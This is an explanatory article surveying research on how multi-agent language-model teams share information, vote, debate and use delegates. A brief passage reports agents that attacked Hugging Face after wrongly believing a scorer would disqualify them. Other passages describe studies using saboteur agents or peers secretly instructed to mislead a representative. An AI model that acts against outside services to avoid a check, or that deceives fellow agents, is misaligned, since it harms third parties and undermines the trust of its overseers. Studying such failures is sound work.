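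One possible cause is that the agents misjudged the stock. When the guests' tastes were described in words, GPT-5.1 overestimated the available amount of 47% of the ingredients on average. But across all the models, such errors explained less than 4% of the variation in the gap between teams and single agents on these menus. The ingredient rules were the same as for menus with ratings, where every GPT-5.1 menu was valid. Perhaps the agents used too many of their limited messages to discuss the guests' tastes, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

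On task allocation, nearly all of the GPT-5.1 team's plans were valid, but they were worth less than the single agent's. One transcript shows how divided information can make a team too cautious. The three agents saw 63, 74 and 204 units of ingredients, 341 in total, but some of them mistook their own share for the total. They rejected a workable plan from the solver, and the leader went along with them. In a run of the same case without the solver, the leader planned for only 63 units, so its plan was valid but small.

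Qwen3-30B did better as a team for a different reason. Its single agent broke a constraint in 60% of its plans, although its valid plans were better, averaging about 90 against 65 for the team. In another transcript, a single agent calculated that a set of tasks would take a worker seven hours, noted that only six were available, and assigned the tasks anyway. When a team discussed the same case, an agent rejected a proposal that exceeded its own limits. Discussion can therefore catch violations that a single agent might let through.

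Wang and colleagues separated the effects of information and discussion by giving every member of some teams the complete facts and still having them deliberate. On task allocation without tools, a GPT-5.1 team with complete facts scored 96, a single agent scored 92, and a team with divided facts scored 80. Discussion therefore added about four points, and dividing the facts lowered the score by about 15. With GLM-4.7, the team with complete facts scored 80, the single agent 59, and the team with divided facts 60, so the gain from discussion and the loss from dividing the facts almost cancelled out.

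These comparisons may exaggerate the value of having several agents. The single agent had one attempt, while a team had up to six rounds to revise its plan. A single agent that had to check its own plan several times might catch many of the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' internal reasoning, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

### Larger groups can split into camps

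A larger team is more likely to have both the decisive fact and misleading ones. Pavlova and Tanaka ran the flag game with groups of 4 to 128 GPT-4o agents that talked in pairs. The average share of agents that ended with the right answer peaked in groups of 16 agents and declined in larger groups.

The table shows how the runs ended. A run reached consensus if a large majority of agents, at least 85% in the main analysis, named the same country. The agents were split into camps if there was no consensus and at least two countries had substantial support. In the remaining runs, opinions were more scattered. The ranges show how the results change with stricter or looser definitions.

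| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Groups of 16 did better on average than groups of four, though they did not reach a correct consensus more often. They did better because a wrong consensus became rarer, and some agents in a divided group still had the right answer. Divided groups were already common at 16 agents and became the usual outcome at 128.

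Pavlova and Tanaka explain the splits with a model in which some agents hold evidence that clearly favours the true country, others hold evidence that seems to favour a particular rival, and the rest copy what they hear. In one example, about 29% of crops point to the true country and 16% to the rival. The chance that a group contains at least one agent with each kind of evidence is 34% with four agents, 69% with eight and 93% with 16. Once both kinds are present, neither side can convert the other, and both keep sending messages that win over undecided agents.

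This explains the splits better than it explains the drop in accuracy. When the shares of true and misleading evidence stay fixed, average accuracy in the model does not peak at an intermediate group size. It peaks only when Pavlova and Tanaka use the shares they measured in the individual runs, and the peak is then at 32 agents instead of 16. They also stress that the game is a simplified test whose results may not apply to deployed agents.

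Large groups are also harder to correct. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave a clear crop to one agent in eight, accuracy improved by 40% in groups of eight but only by about 17% in groups of 128. They still consider a split less dangerous than a false consensus, because at least one agent still has the right answer. But a divided group has to make one decision, so this helps only if the group has a way to identify that answer.

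### Teams that dilute their experts

In a hidden profile, no agent knows enough to decide alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which one agent did know enough. Teams of four agents discussed a task for four rounds, speaking in random order, and then took a majority vote. One task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent was made the expert by being given NASA's reasoning about the items. The team's error was the difference between its rank and NASA's for each item, added up over all 15 items.

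The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when the team was not told who the expert was, and 82% larger when it was told. In a similar task about a fire at sea, the team's error was 56% larger without this information and 59% larger with it. The agents therefore had trouble making use of an expert even when they were told who it was.

Transcripts from the Moon task suggest why. In one discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater should not move up the ranking. Another agent acknowledged the point but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues found that teams did worse when their members compromised more and better when they deferred more to the expert, both in the Moon task and in a hidden profile about a student election. The pattern was not statistically significant in the task about the fire at sea. The researchers suspect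 that training models to be agreeable contributes to the problem, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training.

These tasks used two small and older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues tested stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five benchmarks and reported that teams fell short of their best member by 6% to 41%. But the "best member" could change from question to question, because the comparison counted a question as correct if any model in the team had the right answer.

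The gap is much smaller when the team is compared with the best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the team scored 28%, the best single model 29% and the imaginary chooser 47.5%. The team trailed the best single model by two points or less on four of the five benchmarks and by about ten on MATH-500, a set of math problems. With 100 questions per benchmark, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. When the researchers told the team which agent was most expert on each question, it beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but real teams would rarely know this. The evidence that discussion badly dilutes expertise therefore comes mainly from the small models.

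### Why neither more suspicion nor more openness is enough

Compromise has an advantage when the agent that disagrees is wrong. Suppose three agents put an item in 5th place, a fourth puts it in 13th, and the team settles on the average, 7th. The team is off by six places if the fourth agent is an expert and 13th is correct, but by only two if the fourth agent is a saboteur and 5th is correct. With eight agents, seven of which say 5th, the average is 6th, so the team is off by seven places if the lone agent is right and by one if it is wrong.

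More generally, let *w* be the weight that the team gives to the lone agent's opinion, from 0 to 1. The team's error is 8 × (1 − *w*) places if the lone agent is right and 8 × *w* places if it is wrong. The two errors always add up to eight, so raising *w* reduces the error when the lone agent is an expert but increases it by the same amount when the agent is a saboteur.

Pappu and colleagues observed the second half of this trade-off, resistance to sabotage. They gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's result hardly got worse. But these runs included no expert, so they do not show whether a team could resist a saboteur and still listen to an expert.

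Anthropic separately tested how agents handle an unreliable source. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as this rate increased, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that became more suspicious of unusual reports would do better on this test but worse in a hidden profile, where the unusual report is the one that matters.

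The flag game shows that how much weight agents should give each other's answers also depends on who hears whom. When agents could see everyone's current answer, prompts that told them to give the others' answers more weight raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, accuracy peaked with prompts that told them to favour the others' messages moderately, and fell with prompts that told them to follow those messages readily. Agents talking in pairs hear only a few messages at a time, so they can easily pick up a mistake and pass it on.

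Models also differ in how readily they conform. Pavlova and Tanaka gave single agents a crop that fitted only one country, then filled their memory with messages that named another country. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept the right answer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it more often as the false messages accumulated.

Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's tests, so an agent can improve on one without getting worse on the other. The trade-off is unavoidable only if an agent gives every lone opinion the same weight. An agent can tell the two tests apart by checking whether other reports contradict a claim. The scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually conflicts with what other scouts have said. In a hidden profile, no one else can confirm a private fact, but it doesn't conflict with anything either. An agent can therefore stop trusting a source that several others contradict, while still taking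 an unconfirmed fact seriously and asking for the document behind it.

People also have institutions that make trust conditional, and Anthropic's examples are reputation, courts and peer review. A court can discount testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome and still protect a lone witness. Agents often don't even have a record of who was right before. This may have mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Pavlova and Tanaka, a few agents wrongly concluded from a research paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify some of their solutions. The belief spread through a shared message board and helped motivate the attack.

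## Voting, consensus and decision by a leader

A team may still disagree after discussion, so it needs a decision rule. The standard for a good rule depends on what the team is deciding. When agents share a goal and disagree about a fact, such as whether a job will fit in a machine's memory, a good rule often finds the right answer. There may be no right answer when agents serve different users and disagree about whose job should run first, and the rule then determines which users' interests take priority.

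### The main decision rules

*MALLM*, a software framework for running discussions between agents, sorts decision rules into voting, consensus and decision by a judge, as *MALLM* (2025) explains. The most common versions are:

- Plurality voting: each agent has one vote, and the option with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them.
- Approval voting: each agent votes for every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins.
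- Ranked voting: each agent puts the options in order. A Borda count gives points for each place. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to the next choice on each ballot, then repeats this until one option wins.
- Consensus: the agents talk until enough of them accept the same answer. "Enough" can mean a majority (more than half), a supermajority (such as two thirds) or unanimity (everyone). This number is the group's quorum.
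- Decision by a judge or leader: one agent reads the others' answers, then picks one or writes its own.

Early designers used only a few of these methods. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems built on language models in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. Most either let one agent decide or took a plurality vote, and none asked agents to rank the options.

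### One set of ballots and three winners

Different rules can produce different results from the same preferences. Suppose four of the nine agents now come from group A, three from B and two from C, and they vote on which group's jobs should start first. Every agent ranks its own group first. Group C's jobs are short, so the agents from A and B would rather wait for C than for each other. Group C's agents prefer B to A.

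| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from group A | A | C | B |
| 3 from group B | B | C | A |
| 2 from group C | C | B | A |

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, B 3, C 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | C drops out, then B 5, A 4 | B |
| Borda count (2 points for first place, 1 for second) | A 8, B 8, C 11 | C |
| Approval, if every agent approves its top two | A 4, B 5, C 9 | C |
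| Majority, supermajority or unanimity on first choices | No group has five votes | None |
| Leader | The leader's own choice | A, B or C |

Group C comes last under plurality, but it is the Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat each rival in a direct vote (A by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3). The result of approval voting depends on how many options each agent approves. If each approved only its first choice, A would win.

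### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Some ballots have no Condorcet winner. Suppose each group has three agents again, and they vote as follows:

- Group A's agents rank A first, then B, then C.
- Group B's agents rank B first, then C, then A.
- Group C's agents rank C first, then A, then B.

Suppose nine agents vote on which of three groups, A, B or C, goes first. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 3. This is a Condorcet cycle, so whichever group goes first, two thirds of the agents would prefer a different one. If the agents vote between two groups and then between the winner and the third, the third group always wins, so an agent that sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

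The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble has no complete cure. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

1. It turns every possible set of ballots into a consistent group ranking, without cycles.
2. If every agent prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of two options depends only on how the agents order those two.
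4. No single agent's ranking always decides.

Plurality voting violates the third condition. In the ballots with groups of four, three and two, A beats B by 4 votes to 3. If group C withdraws its jobs, B beats A by 5 to 4, although no agent has changed how it ranks A against B. A leader that imposes its own ranking meets every condition except the last.

The theorem only shows that some ballots will cause trouble, and many cause none. Zhao and colleagues take it to mean that every voting system has fundamental flaws, and they recommend offering agents several rules. The theorem also covers only rankings. Agents could give scores instead, but then a nine from one agent has to mean the same as a nine from another. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent with extreme scores could dominate the result.

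### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet gave a reason to trust majorities on questions with a right answer. Suppose there are two options, and each agent is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single agent, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

With nine agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when five or more of them are:

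P(5) + P(6) + P(7) + P(8) + P(9) = 0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 = 0.901

Now suppose that half the time all nine agents copy one agent's answer, and the rest of the time they answer independently. The majority is then right 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 80% of the time. The correlation between any two agents' answers is 0.5.

| Number of agents | Majority right, independent agents | Majority right, agents that copy half the time |
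|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 85% |

Nine agents that copy half the time are therefore less reliable than five independent ones, and adding more such agents cannot raise the group's accuracy above 85%. The theorem also implies that voting makes a group less accurate than a single agent when each agent is usually wrong. If each agent is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because its facts are misleading, nine independent agents reach a correct majority about 10% of the time.

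Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a similar result for more than two options. If agents are more likely to choose the right answer than any other single answer, a large enough group will almost certainly choose it by plurality vote, even if fewer than half the agents support it on average. For example, a large group will do well if each agent chooses the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time.

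### Correlated errors

When a team's agents are copies of one model, a vote can filter out random errors but can't correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a single agent running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 81% of arithmetic questions correctly, and a vote among five such agents raised this to 99%. On medical questions, voting raised accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%. If the agents' errors had been independent and equally likely on every medical question, the vote would have scored at least 93%, so most of the medical errors must have been shared.

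Using different models helps a vote less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is natural because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but it harms a vote whatever the cause. If five of nine agents are wrong and their votes are split over three options, the four correct votes can still win, but they lose if all five choose the same wrong option.

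Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the leaderboard with 71 models, having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. A designer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore find that their errors are less independent than expected. These leaderboards predate current models, but the link with accuracy gives little reason to expect stronger models to err more independently.

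### Voting and consensus compared

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested four voting rules and three consensus rules on teams of three agents with a common goal. The agents in a team ran on the same model, Llama 3 with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and each played a different expert. The voting teams discussed the question for three rounds before they voted. The consensus teams could stop as soon as enough agents accepted the latest answer.

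Three of the tasks mainly tested knowledge: MMLU (57 subjects), the harder MMLU-Pro, and GPQA (difficult science questions). The other three tested reasoning: StrategyQA (questions that take several steps), MuSR (murder mysteries), and SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text that may not contain the answer). The table shows average scores out of 100. The voting averages leave out approval voting.

| Task | Small model, voting | Small model, consensus | Large model, voting | Large model, consensus | Large model, single agent |
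|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

With the small model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on the reasoning tasks, while consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on the knowledge tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes them check each other's facts.

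Voting's lead on reasoning came mostly from two tasks, MuSR (26.4 points) and SQuAD 2.0 (13.1 points). On StrategyQA, it was only 0.2 points. On MuSR, the small model often failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. The large model didn't have this problem, and its consensus teams slightly outperformed its voting teams. On SQuAD 2.0, voting did better on questions whose answers were in the text, and consensus did better on the rest, so the winner depends on the mix of questions. With the large model, voting's average lead on reasoning shrank to 4.4 points and consensus's lead on knowledge shrank to 0.7.

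In a team of three, two agents are enough for both a majority and a supermajority of "over 66%", so the two rules should have given the same results. Their scores still differed by up to 3.9 points on a single task, which gives an idea of how noisy the results are.

Approval voting failed instead because agents approved nearly everything and tied. On MMLU, this left 59% of the small model's votes without a decision. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute this to the models' agreeableness, which also made agents refine the first answer they saw instead of offering their own. Having every agent write a draft before reading the others' raised accuracy on StrategyQA by about 3 points. Letting agents share only their solutions after each round, with no other discussion, raised it by about 7.

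More discussion before a vote seemed to lower accuracy. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to ten on StrategyQA, accuracy drifted slightly downwards, but the results were noisy and accuracy jumped at the tenth round. Accuracy tended to rise slightly as they added agents.

### Letting one agent decide

The experiments grew out of a master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), which also tested a judge, a new agent that read the final answers after three rounds of discussion and wrote its own. With the large model, the judge had the best score of any rule on StrategyQA (82.9) and the best of any team on MuSR (64.2). It did worse than voting on SQuAD 2.0, and no rule was best on every benchmark.

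In the thesis, a single agent also did better than teams on a set of hard maths problems. The single agent, running on the large model, solved about 27%, while teams solved 23% with consensus, 19% with a judge and 12% with voting.

A leader's accuracy also depends on the information it gets from other agents. Zhao and colleagues had one agent answer MMLU questions after seeing the others' ballots. A GPT-4 leader scored 82.1%, about the same as a vote, while a GPT-4 agent that decided without seeing the other ballots scored 75.6%. When the leader received random ballots instead, its score fell to 70.9%. With Qwen-1.5-110B, a leader given random ballots scored 46.3%, compared with 72.8% when it decided without seeing any. In the same test, scores under the six rules that count rankings, including plurality, differed by at most 0.8 points for each of the eight models. The choice of rule probably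 matters little when most agents have the same first choice, and much more when their rankings conflict, as they do for the three groups with jobs to run.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agents and so approve their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

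### Whether debate improves on a vote

A debate usually ends with a vote, so a good result may come more from the vote than from the debate. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. Teams of five agents answered questions from seven benchmarks.

| Model | Single agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
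|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the whole gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic. The vote was right on 99% of arithmetic questions before the debate and on 76% after two rounds. On the other six benchmarks, the same form of debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote had the higher average even without arithmetic. A larger Qwen model did equally well with either method on the two benchmarks Choi and colleagues tested. When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84% on medical questions and the vote 82%.

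To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of points. Suppose an agent has seven points for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 70%. It then hears one answer from another agent with the same belief and adds a point for that answer. With probability 0.7 the answer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 8/11, or 73%. With probability 0.3 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 7/11, or 64%. The average is

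0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.70

which is where the agent started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale. One debate may lead an agent to the truth and another may lead it astray, but the average belief doesn't move. The result requires an agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it hears from.

Debate can still make the final vote less accurate, because agents that listen to each other become more alike. In the jury example, copying lowered the majority's accuracy from 90% to 80%, even though each agent was still right 70% of the time. This may partly explain the results on the arithmetic questions.

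The model ignores the content of arguments, so an agent adds one point for each answer whether the other agent gives a valid proof or a guess. If right answers were more persuasive and counted for 1.5 points, the average belief in the example would rise to 70.8% after one message. Replies to Choi and colleagues mostly look for ways to give right answers such an advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with being right. It also suggests starting with more varied answers, so that the team is more likely to have the right one from the start. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to debate so that an agent's private criticism of what it hears points towards the truth. Both arguments depend on a condition that has to be tested for each model. Kaesberg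 notes, for instance, that language models tend to be overconfident.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares a proof by Choi and colleagues with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two proofs don't contradict each other, since they make different assumptions about how agents learn from what they hear. *When Debate Helps* (2026) offers a practical test. Debate helps when only a minority of agents propose the right answer, which a vote would discard, and the team can verify that answer, for example by checking a proof or running a program.

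The points above apply to questions where every agent can see all the relevant information. In a hidden profile, such as the choice between two machines to rent, each agent holds only some of the facts, so a vote without discussion would fail. Debate lets the agents share those facts, which voting cannot do.

### Agreement without evidence

Agents that can see each other's choices may agree even when neither option is better. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. They repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.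 *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority, and one formula described nearly all of them. Let *m* be the lead of the first option, which is its share of the agents minus the share of the other option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

*β* is the model's "majority force". At *β* = 0, an agent chooses either option with equal probability. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, so *m* = 0.2. At *β* = 1, an agent chooses that option with probability 60%, which reproduces the existing split. At *β* = 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority grows. A stable majority therefore requires *β* above 1. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, *β* must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size (2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000).

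For most models, *β* fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In groups of 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached full agreement. The evidence at 1,000 agents is limited to a single run with GPT-4 Turbo and a measurement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force, which was still well above the threshold. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

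Researchers disagree about why the limit exists. De Marzo and colleagues link it to the models' general ability. They found that the models could count about equally well in lists of different lengths. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the experiment and attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognised a split of 75% to 25% in groups of any size, but had trouble spotting a narrow majority in a long list. If that is correct, showing agents a count instead of a list should allow larger groups to agree.

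This convergence is useful when any shared answer will do, as when agents need a common file name. It can mislead on a question of fact, since a thousand agents may agree only because chance tipped the group one way at the start. A team can reduce this risk by collecting every agent's answer before showing any of them. De Marzo and colleagues didn't test whether agents also follow the majority when they have evidence against it.

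### Votes that divide a resource

The experiments by Zhao, Kaesberg and Choi and their colleagues scored teams on accuracy, so they can't show which rule is best for dividing a resource between users. The jury theorem doesn't help either, because adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right about a fact, not more likely to be fair.

Suppose the three groups of three agents vote on the plan that fills the machine with the six jobs from groups A and B and leaves group C with nothing. Groups A and B have six of the nine votes, enough for a majority or a two-thirds supermajority, so they can impose this plan every night.

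Requiring unanimity would protect group C but let any agent block any plan. The result depends on what happens if the agents don't agree. If the machine stands idle, a stubborn agent can threaten everyone with the loss of a night's work. If the machine picks six jobs at random, every agent already has a two-in-three chance of running its job and little reason to accept less.

Agents with different users may also have a reason to misstate their preferences. In the ballots with groups of four, three and two, plurality voting gives group C's agents their last choice, A. If they vote for B instead of their own group, B wins by 5 to 4. A user who is able to add agents could also gain votes by doing so.

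Many decisions combine both kinds of question. How long group C's jobs will take is a factual question, so the agents can pool their estimates and check them the next morning. Whether short jobs should go ahead of group A's four long ones depends on how much each user's waiting time should count, and an accurate forecast doesn't settle that.

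## Representing groups through delegates

A delegate is an agent that speaks or votes for a group of agents or users. Large populations need delegates because the number of messages grows faster than the number of agents. If 900 agents each send one message to all the others, they have 900 × 899 = 809,100 messages to read. If they instead form 30 groups of 30, message only the others in their group, and each group sends one delegate to a second meeting run the same way, the total falls by a factor of 30 to 26,970.

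Delegates can also give a small group a larger share of the discussion. When nine agents from groups of five, three and one all meet, the agent in the group of one sends one message in nine, compared with one in three when only a delegate from each group attends. But a delegate that reports a single position for its group leaves out the views of members who disagreed, and this can change the result.

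### How a minority can win

Suppose nine agents in three groups of three vote on whether to shut down their shared machine for an upgrade. Each delegate votes with the majority of its group.

| Group | For | Against | Delegate's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | For |
| B | 2 | 1 | For |
| C | 0 | 3 | Against |
| **Total** | **4** | **5** | **2 to 1 for** |

Four supporters beat five opponents because the supporters in groups A and B win narrowly, while group C's unanimous opposition counts as only one vote. This procedure is called a compound majority, or a majority of majorities. Four supporters can be placed among the nine agents in 126 ways, and they win in 27 of them (21%). Anyone who assigns agents to groups can produce such a result on purpose.

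Each further layer of delegates lowers the share of supporters needed. With 27 agents in nine groups of three, whose delegates again form groups of three, eight supporters (about 30%) can be enough. With 81 agents and one more layer, 16 supporters (about 20%) can be enough.

Using delegates does less harm when the agents share a goal and vote on a question of fact. In the jury example, where nine independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a direct majority vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 88% for a majority vote of three delegates from groups of three.

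Delegates can avoid the problem by reporting their group's count instead of its majority. In the example, they would report 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 0 to 3, for a total of 4 to 5. Software can easily pass on these numbers, so a compound majority makes sense only if there is a reason to treat each group as a single voter.

### How many votes each group should have

Suppose groups of 4, 16 and 36 agents send one delegate each. If each delegate casts all its votes one way, the groups need a rule for how many votes each delegate has, because they differ in size.

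| Rule | Votes | Groups that can win | Fewest supporters that can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1, 1, 1 | Any two | 12 of 56 |
| Votes by size | 4, 16, 36 | The largest alone | 19 of 56 |
| Square root of size | 2, 4, 6 | The largest with either of the others | 22 of 56 |

Under equal votes, for example, three agents in the smallest group and nine in the middle one can outvote the other 44.

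Equal votes are appropriate when each group counts as one party, perhaps because all its agents work for the same user. They can also suit questions of fact if each group's agents run on one model and make the same mistakes, since 36 agents may then provide little more evidence than four. Weighting votes by group size is appropriate when the members of a group have the same interest, so that a decision that helps the largest group helps all 36 of its agents.

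The square-root rule, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, assumes that each agent votes within its group as if flipping its own coin. An agent influences the joint decision only when its vote changes its delegate's position. If another coin flip settles ties, an agent's vote changes that position 37.5% of the time in a group of four, 19.6% in a group of 16 and 13.2% in a group of 36. The chance roughly halves when the group becomes four times as large, so the delegate needs about twice the influence to make up for it.

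With only three groups, however, votes are a poor measure of influence. Even when the delegates with two and four votes vote together, they can only tie with the delegate who has six. If a coin flip settles that tie too, the largest group's delegate has three times the influence of either of the others, even though one of them has twice as many votes as the other. The rule works better with many groups. It also assumes that agents vote independently of one another, which is doubtful for copies of one model because they tend to agree.

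### Dividing places instead of voting

When agents have different users, their delegates can divide the available places among the groups instead of voting on a single plan. Suppose groups A, B and C have five, three and one agents, each agent has one job, and the machine can run six jobs a night. The groups should get 3.33, 2 and 0.67 places in proportion to their size.

The method of largest remainders first gives each group the whole number in its share, which is three, two and zero. The remaining place goes to group C, which has the largest fraction left over, so the final allocation is three, two and one.

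The D'Hondt method divides each group's size by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each of the six highest results, shown here in bold, gives its group one place.

| Group | Size ÷ 1 | Size ÷ 2 | Size ÷ 3 | Size ÷ 4 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **5** | **2.5** | **1.67** | **1.25** | 4 |
| B | **3** | **1.5** | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |

Group C gets nothing because its highest result, 1, is below 1.25, the lowest result that wins a place. If the groups used D'Hondt every night, group C's job would never run. The largest remainder method gives group C a place here, but under that method a group can lose a place when capacity grows. Group C gets one place if the machine runs four jobs, none if it runs five, and one again if it runs six. This can't happen under D'Hondt, because it assigns places one at a time.

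Much of the difficulty comes from rounding the shares separately each night. Over three nights there are 18 places, and the exact shares are 10, 6 and 2. The delegates could agree on 3, 2 and 1 places for two nights and 4, 2 and 0 for the third.

### Bound and free delegates

A bound delegate has to vote as its group instructed, while a free delegate can change its vote based on what it hears. In the earlier example, groups of four, three and two agents each want their own jobs to start first. If each delegate is bound to its group's first choice, A, B and C get one vote each and none wins. Free delegates from A and B could settle on C, which each group prefers to the other.

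Instructions can also lock in a mistake. In the hidden profile about renting a machine, every agent prefers the worse machine until it hears the others' private facts. If groups bound their delegates before that discussion, the delegates would all vote for the worse machine. But a delegate without binding instructions may give away too much or misjudge what its group would accept. A group can limit this risk by giving its delegate a full ranking of the options, or by requiring its own approval before any deal takes effect, though each approval takes time and messages.

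*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily other agents can mislead a free representative. Five peers each answered a question and gave a reason, usually in one sentence. The representative read their answers in random order and chose a final answer for the user. Between zero and five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong answer.

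The table shows the representative's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some questions contained enough evidence to identify the right answer, and for the rest the right answer was that nobody could know. The misleading peers ran on GPT-4o in every row. o4-mini is a model trained to reason before it answers.

| Misleading peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
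|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, enough evidence** | 99% | 99% | 98% | 79% | 60% | 52% |
| **o4-mini, enough evidence** | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 83% | 72% |
| **GPT-4o, too little evidence** | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
| **o4-mini, too little evidence** | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

The representatives' accuracy fell sharply once the misleading peers had a majority. They still did much better than a delegate bound by a simple vote among the peers, which would then have been wrong every time. Their instructions were also to combine all the agents' views into one conclusion, so some of what Ko and colleagues call conformity may be obedience to those instructions.

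Misleading peers lowered a representative's accuracy more when they ran on a more capable model than its own. A representative running on the small model Qwen2.5 7B answered 30% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly when its three misleading peers ran on the same model, 23% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, and 25% when they ran on GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o peers did less damage than Qwen2.5 14B peers because models from the same family are more easily swayed by each other's arguments.

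The length of a misleading peer's response mattered mainly when the question contained enough evidence to answer it. On such questions about race and ethnicity, the 14B representative's accuracy fell from 91% to 81% when one misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of a sentence. On MMLU-Pro, the same change lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points in every subject area. Appeals to expertise or logic also made misleading peers more effective against the 14B model on MMLU-Pro, but not against the 7B model.

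### Votes that agents can pass on

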